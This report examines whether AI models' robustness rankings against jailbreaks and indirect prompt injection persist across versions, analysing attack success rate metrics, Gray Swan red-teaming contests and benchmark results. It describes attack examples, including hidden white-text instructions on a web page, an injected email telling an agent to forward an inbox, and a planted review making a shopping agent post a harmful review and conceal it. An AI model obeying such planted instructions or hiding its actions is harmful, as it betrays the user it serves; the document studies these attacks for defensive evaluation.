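# Do robustness differences between frontier AI models persist across model versions?

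## What a robustness ranking measures and what it would mean for one to last

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems on the market at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). These companies replace their models often, and in November 2025 all three released a new one within about a week. The models differ in robustness, which is how well they resist attempts to make them misbehave. Developers, outside testers and the organisers of hacking contests all publish robustness comparisons.

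A ranking describes the versions that somebody tested, but the people who consult it usually want to know about future versions. For example, a company may be choosing a supplier for two years, or an official may be deciding what a security certificate should cover. If the developer whose model is hardest to trick today will probably also have the hardest model to trick next year, the ranking is information about the developer. If the order changes with every release, the ranking only describes models that will soon be replaced. These cases are harder to tell apart than they seem, because a ranking can change even when the models haven't.

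### Two weaknesses, two victims

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer's training or filters were meant to block. For example, if a school's chatbot refuses to write insults about classmates, a pupil might get them by asking for a scene from a play in which a jealous character insults a rival, and giving the rival a classmate's name and haircut. Most jailbreaks work on only one or a few requests, but a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain.

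Indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short) is an attack on an agent, a model that carries out a task on its own with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows it. For example, someone asks an agent to summarise a recipe page. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to end its summary with the word "pineapple", and the agent does so. This is harmless, but an attacker could use an email in the same way to instruct the agent to forward the whole inbox.

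*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in an injection an outsider works against the intent of the user. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas an injection harms the person whose agent it is, through leaked data, deleted files or emails sent in that person's name. The defences need not overlap much. Resisting a jailbreak means telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but an injected request to forward an email is harmless except for where it came from. So a good rank on one weakness is not evidence of a good rank on the other until somebody tests both.

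A third term, direct prompt injection, muddies the published record. Here the user types the overriding instruction into the conversation, which makes it a close relative of the jailbreak. Anthropic used to publish direct results next to indirect ones and stopped with the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, on the ground that direct injection involves a malicious user and not a third party. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports safety and capability tests of a new model.)

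### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute divided the number of policy violations by the number of user sessions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent both takes the harmful action and conceals it. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.6 counts only the injections that the model encountered, because an injection cannot affect an agent that never reaches the page containing it.

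The same runs can yield very different rates, depending on what is counted. In that browser test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 5.06% of individual attempts, and that the attacker succeeded at least once in ten tries in 16.20% of scenarios. A ranking that sets one model's per-attempt rate against another's per-scenario rate is therefore not a valid comparison.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons make this mistake. In one study it discusses, a new jailbreaking method had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. The new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the older method got a single response. The judge, meaning the person or (usually) program that decides whether an attack worked, can also distort a comparison. In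 the paper's example, two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes on one system are more often false alarms. The paper also cites a real case in which two automated judges frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

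Tests also differ in whether the attacker can learn. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat on the next version, but a developer can prepare for it, deliberately or not. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

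Adaptive tests are more convincing for a single model, but they make it harder to compare developers because the attacker has to learn on some developer's model. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for several models from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but warns that comparisons across models call for caution because Shade had trained against Claude models. A small experiment in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this could matter. It tested three automated attackers on two models, with up to 1,000 attempts per harmful request. The attacker that its makers had trained on a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 75% against GPT-4.1-mini. With another attacker, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly weaker than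 Llama-3.1-8B, and with the third, the order depended on which of two automated judges did the scoring. If training has the same effect on Shade, its results make Claude models look less robust relative to their rivals than they are.

An adaptive attacker also improves over time. In Shade's original computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% of the time when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of the attacker, and Anthropic reported a 28.0% success rate for single attempts against the same model in the same mode. The two figures appear in different system cards, and a reader who compared them could wrongly conclude that the model had become much less robust.

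A model's robustness rank is specific to a surface, meaning a setting in which an agent works and an attacker can reach it. Testers commonly use four surfaces: coding, browsing, computer use (where the agent clicks and types on a screen), and tool use (where the agent calls functions such as a booking system).

A robustness figure also describes either a bare model or a product. Developers surround their models with safeguards (filters, classifiers and monitors) that are separate from the model's training. In a browser test that Anthropic ran on its own models, with 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% of the attacks it encountered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a bare model (12.0% against 13.8%) but worse with the safeguards on (2.4% against 1.9%). Half a percentage point on two or three thousand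 attempts may well be luck, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal, but it does show that a bare model's rate is a poor guide to the product's. Plain instructions can also have an effect. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where a standing set of instructions comes with every conversation, than through the programming interface without one. A headline figure may therefore describe only the product. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from the technology news site The Decoder, reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, but that result was for Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own agent on the same model will not necessarily get the same result.

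### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

Attackers can usually try again, so testers often report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attacks on a scenario succeeds. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures are 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Gray Swan ran the test on a benchmark of attacks saved from a public contest. Anthropic published the results in a chart at the model's launch, and *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists all the chart's values.

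The launch chart's figures almost certainly cover direct injection and jailbreaks as well as indirect injection, although The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and others reported them as injection rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect injection alone and another that combines all three kinds of attack. The launch chart ranks the models in the order Anthropic describes for the combined chart (Opus 4.5 first, then Sonnet 4.5, then Haiku 4.5). For indirect injection alone, Anthropic later gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% at a hundred attempts, after it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors. Reading 63% as the chance that a determined attacker's poisoned web page gets through therefore overstates that chance by a factor of nearly four.

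The three figures are still a good way to see how repeated attempts work. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured rates are 33.6% and 63%, so the formula is a little too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred.

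The mistake is using one *p* for every scenario. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula on jailbreak data for several frontier models and found that it holds for each harmful prompt taken separately. It fails for the average over prompts when some have a tiny chance of success, because those remain unbroken long after the easy ones have been broken. A crude version of this idea fits Opus 4.5 surprisingly well. If 63% of scenarios break with probability 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% never break, applying the formula to the breakable scenarios gives overall success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Three numbers are too few to show that the scenarios divide this way, and repeated use of similar attacks would also flatten the curve. But some scenarios must be far harder to break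 than others, or at least harder for this set of attacks.

Two models can therefore swap places in a ranking as *k* grows. Suppose one model fails 4% of the time on every scenario, while another fails 10% of the time on half its scenarios and never on the rest. At one attempt, the first model has the lower failure rate, 4% against 5%. At ten attempts they are about level. At a hundred, the first has failed on 98% of scenarios and the second on 50%. Something similar happens in real data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B had no stubborn prompts, and its attack success rate climbed much faster with repeated attempts than the other models' rates did. Chouldechova and colleagues changed only the settings that control how two Llama 2 models pick their words. Over most of the range, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts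 rose with the randomness.

Among current-style frontier models, the published cases of two models swapping rank as attempts increase are less clear-cut. In the launch chart that Willison transcribed, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are nearly tied at one attempt, with attack success rates of 12.5% and 12.6%, but Gemini 3 Pro is about four points worse at a hundred (92.0% against 87.8%). The computer-use test in the Opus 4.6 card shows a larger swap between two Anthropic models tested without safeguards or extended thinking. Opus 4.5 had a much higher attack success rate than Sonnet 4.5 at one attempt (35.4% against 19.0%) but a lower one at 200 (85.7% against 92.9%). However, all the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals and that Opus 4.5's lead at 200 attempts rests on one of them. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.5 was more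 robust than Sonnet 4.5 at both one and 200 attempts.

### Successors and siblings

A claim that robustness lasts is about a model and its successor. Product names make successors easy to confuse with siblings, which are models from the same generation. Developers sell several tiers at once, as Anthropic did in its Claude 4.5 generation with Opus at the top, Sonnet below it and Haiku as the small, cheap one. A model line is one such tier followed across versions, so Opus 4.6 is the successor of Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 is a sibling. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a variant for programming, is likewise a sibling of GPT-5.1. Switching on extended thinking does not make a model a new version.

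A point release is a small version step within a model line, such as 4.5 to 4.6 or 5 to 5.1. Developers choose the version numbers, which are a poor guide to how much training went into a change. Anthropic's Opus line, for example, went straight from 4.1 to 4.5.

Developers' own comparisons do not always respect these distinctions. In the coding and computer-use injection tests in its Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic compared the new model with Sonnet 4.5 but not with Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, so the difference in results partly reflects tier. Rankings of developers can have the same problem. If a test uses a developer's top-tier model one year and its middle-tier model the next, that developer may drop a place even if none of its model lines got worse.

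### Four meanings of "lasting"

Even when the attacks, judge, surface and *k* stay the same and the models compared are true successors, "the differences persist" can mean at least four things. The same developer may stay first. The whole order of developers may stay the same. The gaps between ranks may stay the same size, whichever developers hold those ranks. Or each new version may be at least as robust as the one it replaces, regardless of how rivals do. Any of these can hold while the others fail, except that if the whole order stays the same, so does the leader.

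The invented figures below illustrate this. Each is the percentage of scenarios that an attacker breaks within a hundred attempts, so lower is better. The second column is the starting point, and each later column is a different possible next generation.

| Developer | Old versions | Only the leader stays | The order stays | Only the gaps stay | Only "no version is worse" holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
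| A | 10 | 15 | 15 | 65 | 9 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 18 | 45 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 22 | 15 | 20 |

In the column where the order stays the same, A still ranks first, but its lead over the last-placed developer has shrunk from 50 points to 7, which hardly justifies paying more for A. In the last column, every customer who stayed with the same developer is safer than before, but those who chose A because it ranked first now have the second-ranked model.

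Gap size is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on *k* and on whether the scores are subtracted or divided. In the launch chart, Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro grows from about 8 percentage points at one attempt to 29 at a hundred, but as a ratio it shrinks from 2.7 to 1.5. A claim that a gap has narrowed is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how closely two rankings agree across the whole order. It is the number of pairs of models that stand in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that have changed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree. In the column where only the leader stays, the order changes from A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C change order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6,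 or about 0.67.

With four models and no ties, tau can take only seven values, and swapping any two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by a third of a point. A swap between first and second place could send a buyer to a different supplier, but it lowers tau by the same amount as a swap between third and fourth.

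## Public red-teaming competitions of 2025 and 2026

Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests on its Arena, a website where anyone can sign up and win money by getting AI models to break their rules. Two of these contests led to detailed papers that rank models from different developers. The first contest took place in spring 2025, and Gray Swan published the results of the second in March 2026. Most of the developers had newer models in the second contest, so comparing the rankings gives a rough first check of whether differences in robustness persist across model versions.

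Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. All three also helped fund the first contest, although the main sponsor was the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### How the contests work

Each scenario gives an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and gives the contestant a harmful goal. In one scenario from the first contest, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant has to obtain another patient's records. In another, the agent sells insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the contestant has to make it sell 1,250 vials at $350 or more.

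Contestants see the models only under code names such as Polaris and Vulpecula, which keeps a developer's reputation from influencing them, though they can still notice which model is easy to break. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, contestants could be disqualified for trying to identify a model. The rules also banned automated tools, so contestants wrote every attack by hand. AI judges, calibrated by the UK institute and its American counterpart, gave an instant verdict on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the UK institute.

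The prize rules affect what the success rates measure. Most of the first contest's $171,800 in prizes rewarded breaking as many combinations of model and scenario as possible, and breaking the same combination again earned nothing extra. Contestants therefore had a reason to keep trying each combination until they broke it and then move on, so a model's attack success rate mostly reflects how many conversations a contestant needs for each break.

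### The first ranking, spring 2025

Nearly 2,000 people took part in the first contest, between March 8 and April 6, 2025. They held about 1.8 million conversations with 22 models in 44 scenarios, and broke every model in every scenario. The five best contestants each finished with 924 breaks, exactly 44 scenarios times 21 models, so they had probably almost run out of targets. The ranking therefore separates models only by how quickly contestants broke them.

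Gray Swan (2025) published the ranking in May. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with extended thinking, at a 1.47% attack success rate, and second without it, at 1.61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed at 1.85%, and then OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model not made by Anthropic, at 2.41%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was last at 6.49%. Contestants needed about 68 conversations per successful attack against the first-placed model and 15 against the last.

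Some of the rankings mean little because the models in fourth to eighth place (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's o3, o1 and GPT-4.5) all have rates between 2.41% and 2.58%. Of these, o3 was added late and faced only about 14,000 conversations, compared with roughly 80,000 to 100,000 for each of the other four. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the contest, warns that the late start may have inflated o3's rate.

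Seven models, with rates from 2.99% to 4.64%, remained anonymous at their developers' request. The paper lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the eight developers in the contest, but none of the named models in the ranking is theirs, so their models must be among the seven, between 9th and 18th place.

### Why the paper's average is 12.7%

The paper also reports an average attack success rate of 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* repeated this average beside a chart of the models' rates, which range from 1.5% to 6.7%. Since the average is higher than every model's rate in the chart, the two sets of figures must have different denominators.

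The ranking measures breaks per conversation. Gray Swan's table totals 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 conversations across all 22 models, or 3.5%. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, an organiser gave a similar figure of one violation in 25 chats, or 4%. The paper's direct and indirect rates are both higher than 3.5%, so no weighted average of the two can equal it.

The paper does not state the denominator for the 12.7%. The figure may be an average of the scenarios' success rates, with each scenario weighted equally. Suppose contestants break an easy scenario 100 times in 400 conversations and a hard one 100 times in 9,600. The pooled rate is 2%, but the average of the two scenarios' rates is 13%. The prize rules would create this kind of gap, because contestants pile up failed attempts on the hard scenarios. Alternatively, the figure could cover only attacks that contestants submitted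 for judging, which would have to be about a quarter of the conversations. Neither explanation affects the ranking, which uses the same denominator for every model. But the 12.7% is not comparable with the second contest's rates, which are again calculated per conversation.

### The second ranking, published in March 2026

The second contest covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). In one scenario, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review. The attacker has hidden instructions in an existing review, and wins if the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted the five-star one.

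Gray Swan ran the contest and wrote the paper. Anthropic, which made the winning model, proposed the contest and made suggestions on its design and on the paper. OpenAI, Meta and the UK and US government institutes also gave advice or feedback. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also did much better than most models. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

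The scoring rule widened the gap between first and last place, because a harmful action counted only if the agent's visible answer also passed a second test, usually for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those also passed the second test. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed the second test, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the official measure, but only about eight times if harmful actions alone count. GPT-5 took the harmful action in somewhere between 1% and 3% of attempts, so the lead of Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 may be small or nonexistent by this simpler measure. A user whose files an agent has deleted would probably care more about the simpler measure, although a concealed attack is harder to stop.

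Attack success rates also varied by surface, at 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The organisers suggest that coding had the lowest rate because they built those scenarios from real agents' transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, were more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use (1.1% against 0.6% for Opus 4.5, and 16.2% against 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Without computer use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have come last, but by a much smaller margin.

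The models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest, and successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so the ranking is less likely to depend on when the contest stopped. This stability is not evidence that the ranking will last, because the models and the attackers were the same throughout.

The organisers also checked whether more capable models are harder to hijack, measuring capability by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Capability had a weak negative correlation with attack success (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.30). More capable models did slightly better, but a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8%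 of the time against Kimi K2. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. The results rule out a very close link between capability and robustness, but not a moderate one.

### The same attacks on every model

After the contest, Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two that had not taken part. This turned the contest into a static test in which every model faced nearly the same attacks. (Models that cannot read images skipped the computer-use ones.)

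Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time. The Claude models led as a group, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and the GPT models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been last in the contest by a large margin, did better than both at 45%.

The most interesting result for persistence is the 16% attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But this can't explain the whole improvement, because even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. The re-run doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist people trying to break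 it specifically.

Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 re-run attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

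Attacks that work on strong models transfer better than attacks that work on weak ones, which suggests that the models differ largely in how strong an attack they can withstand. If each model had its own weaknesses, attacks on strong models would transfer no better than the rest. This pattern makes it more sensible to rank the models on a single scale. It also makes the most robust model a valuable target because, as Dziemian points out, an attacker who can break it can probably break the others.

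### Who kept their place

The table compares the two rankings by developer. Its percentages should not be compared across columns, because the first contest included both direct and indirect attacks, while the second included only indirect attacks and required concealment.

| Developer | First contest, 22 models | Second contest, 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 5th (1.5% to 2.4%) | 1st with Opus 4.5 (0.5%); its other two models at 1.0% and 1.3% |
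| OpenAI | Six entries from 4th to 19th (2.4% to 4.8%) | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in the leading group |
| xAI | Grok 2 in 15th place (4.2%) | Grok 4 close to the GPT models in the re-run |
| Google | Anonymous, between 9th and 18th (3.0% to 4.6%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro last (8.5%); Gemini 3 Pro only in the re-run |
| Amazon | Anonymous, between 9th and 18th (3.0% to 4.6%) | Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite in the weaker group |
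| Meta | Llama models in 20th and 22nd place (5.9% and 6.5%) | No standard Llama model |
| Cohere, Mistral | 11th (3.7%) and 21st (6.2%) | Absent |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | Absent | All in the weaker group |

Anthropic kept first place with entirely new models, and OpenAI's best models stayed near the top. The rankings below them changed more. Grok 2 was well behind GPT-4o in the first contest, but Grok 4 roughly caught up with its OpenAI contemporaries. Google fell from the middle to last place, and Gemini 3 Pro then made up much of that loss, at least against old attacks.

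Google's fall is partly due to timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available by July 2025, when the paper on the first contest included it in a benchmark, while Opus 4.5 did not come out until November. The second contest therefore compared one of Google's older models with Anthropic's newest. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out at almost the same time as Opus 4.5, would have been a fairer entry. Its 16% in the re-run is still far worse than Opus 4.5's 2.5%, so Anthropic would probably have won anyway, but Google would probably not have come last.

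In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that the models "differed sharply" and that such comparisons can inform users about the models they might adopt. That advice is reasonable for the versions in the contest, but anyone who ruled out Google in March 2026 because of its last place was relying on results for a model that Google had already replaced.

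### Does the developer explain the ranking?

The organisers of the second contest concluded that a model's robustness depends more on its family and how its developer trained it than on its capability. If they are right, robustness rankings should persist across versions as long as developers don't change their training methods much.

The first contest's figures offer some evidence that models from the same developer are similarly robust. Twelve of its named entries came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, each of which entered more than one. Among these twelve, the developer accounts for about 80% of the variance in attack success rates, compared with an average of 18% for random groupings. Much of this is due to Meta's two weak models, however. With only Anthropic and OpenAI included, the share falls to about 42%, compared with 11% for random groupings. OpenAI's own models differed widely.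 GPT-4o placed fourth, while o3-mini was almost twice as vulnerable and placed 16th.

Related models also share particular weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were vulnerable to similar attacks, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Overall attack success rates were also close within each pair, at 1.85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2.41% for GPT-4o and 2.58% for GPT-4.5. But a family can also change a great deal in one generation, as Gemini did between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. Neither contest measured training methods directly, so "training recipe" is mostly a label for whatever differences between developers explain the ranking, since capability does not.

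Attackers' uneven effort could have produced the second ranking. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and four people found all the attacks in four of the five families of reusable attack that the organisers identified. The largest family, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If one of those people had spent the three weeks on a different model, that model's rate might have been higher. The organisers found no sign that the models with high rates had attracted more users, and every model except the late entrant GPT-5.1 faced at least 9,000 attempts. The re-run is better evidence because it largely removes differences in effort, and the same developers still ranked highest. The order at the bottom is less certain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro moved out of last place.

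The settings are a bigger problem for applying the ranking to real products. The contest mostly ranked models without thinking or external filters, because the organisers disabled thinking by default and asked developers to turn filters off. Thinking does not help all models equally. In the re-run, attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. In the first contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate was 1.47% with thinking and 1.61% without, but o3-mini's was higher when it reasoned for longer (4.75% against 4.23%). These effects are too small to move Gemini 2.5 Pro above Opus 4.5, but they could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

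The contests may also help participating developers improve their models. The developers that co-sponsored the first contest received all the attacks. In the second, developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. A developer can train its next model on these attacks, so part of a lasting lead could come from learning what Gray Swan's contestants tend to try. Anthropic was not the only developer with this advantage, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also co-sponsored the first contest.

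### Later rounds

Dziemian promised quarterly updates to the second contest. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched a much larger contest on indirect injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn wrote about the launch, before there were any results. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that all models on the public Arena are "guardrailed" versions. If this means external filters are now on, the newer contests rank models combined with their filters rather than the models alone, and the filters alone could account for a change in the ranking since March.

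In a separate contest that ended on November 27, 2026, attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra least often of the 24 models, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's overview names only these two, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has lost the lead or had no current Claude model in the contest. The gap between the best and worst models is as wide as ever. Fredrikson also recalled that in the Arena's first contest, in September 2024, open models from Chinese companies often fell within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. This is one executive's memory of chatbots from two years earlier, but it fits the published rankings, in which the best OpenAI and Anthropic models have stayed near the top.

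## One injection benchmark run on successive releases

The two contests compared developers at two points in time. Anthropic's system cards come closer to a time series. Since November 2025, they have included benchmark results, usually for the new Claude model, some older Claude models and several competitors' models. Gray Swan builds these benchmarks from contest attacks and runs the tests.

No other large developer publishes anything comparable. The technology news site VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported a single score from one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors (links to outside services such as a mailbox). Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. Only Anthropic showed how the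 attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. Most of what is known about other developers' scores on Gray Swan's benchmarks therefore comes from Anthropic, whose own models have the best scores on them.

### The old benchmark and its replacement

Anthropic first used Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), which gave attackers up to 100 attempts per scenario. By spring 2026, it barely distinguished between Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt and nearly zero at a hundred, across 19 scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

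If a model almost never fails a test, the test can't show whether its successor is better. The Japanese technology news site TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired ART for this reason when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Some other developers' models probably still had room to improve on ART, though. On the combined version of November 2025, attackers broke Gemini 3 Pro in 92% of scenarios within a hundred attempts, so the test might have continued to show differences between rival developers' models for some time.

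The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), which Gray Swan created with the British and American government institutes and several developers, using attacks from its more recent contests. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment the user didn't intend. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan had expanded it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

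The table shows the results for Claude models, counting only indirect injection. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Benchmark | Claude model | One attempt | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Opus 4.5 | – | 16.5% at 100 |
| ART | Opus 4.6 | – | About 18% at 100 (inferred, see below) |
| ART | Mythos Preview | 0.1% | Near zero at 100 |
| IPI, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
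| IPI, July 2026 | Fable 5 | – | 2.8% at 15 |
| IPI, July 2026 | Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% at 15 |
| IPI, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| IPI, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% at 15 |
| IPI, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 |
| IPI, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% at 15 |

Rates at 100 attempts are not comparable with rates at 15. Opus 5 withstood 15 attempts 98% of the time. A hundred attempts is 6.7 times as many, and 0.98 to the power of 6.7 is about 0.87, so an attacker with 100 similar attempts might succeed up to 13% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The fall from 16.5% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 would therefore have looked much smaller if Anthropic had kept reporting results at 100 attempts.

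### A new version of the test can matter as much as a new model

Anthropic reported results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on both versions of IPI. At 15 attempts, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, and the rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Both models looked more than twice as vulnerable, although neither had a new version number. Opus 5's July rate was a little over a third of Opus 4.8's, so changing the test moved the scores about as much as the upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 had, but in the opposite direction.

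The two models kept the same order, and their relative gap barely changed. Fable 5's rate was 1.4 times Opus 5's in July and 1.35 times in September. This is weak evidence that the benchmark's rankings persist across releases, because it covers only one pair of models, and a pair would keep its order half the time by chance.

The new attacks are the most likely reason for the rise. The September results combine attacks from the first two quarters of 2026, and contestants in the later contests had newer models to practise on. If the 28 old scenarios were exactly as hard as before and each scenario counts equally, attacks in the nine new ones would have to succeed against Opus 5 about 13.5% of the time, nearly seven times its July rate, to raise its average to 4.8%. Changing a quarter of the scenarios could therefore more than double a robust model's attack success rate.

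Gray Swan also changed the test conditions in September, when it ran the newest Claude models with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on for the first time. The classifiers pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, including 60% of Fable 5's. This probably doesn't explain the rise, because Anthropic found that attacks succeeded slightly less often on those requests (1.13%) than on the ones Fable 5 answered itself (1.43%).

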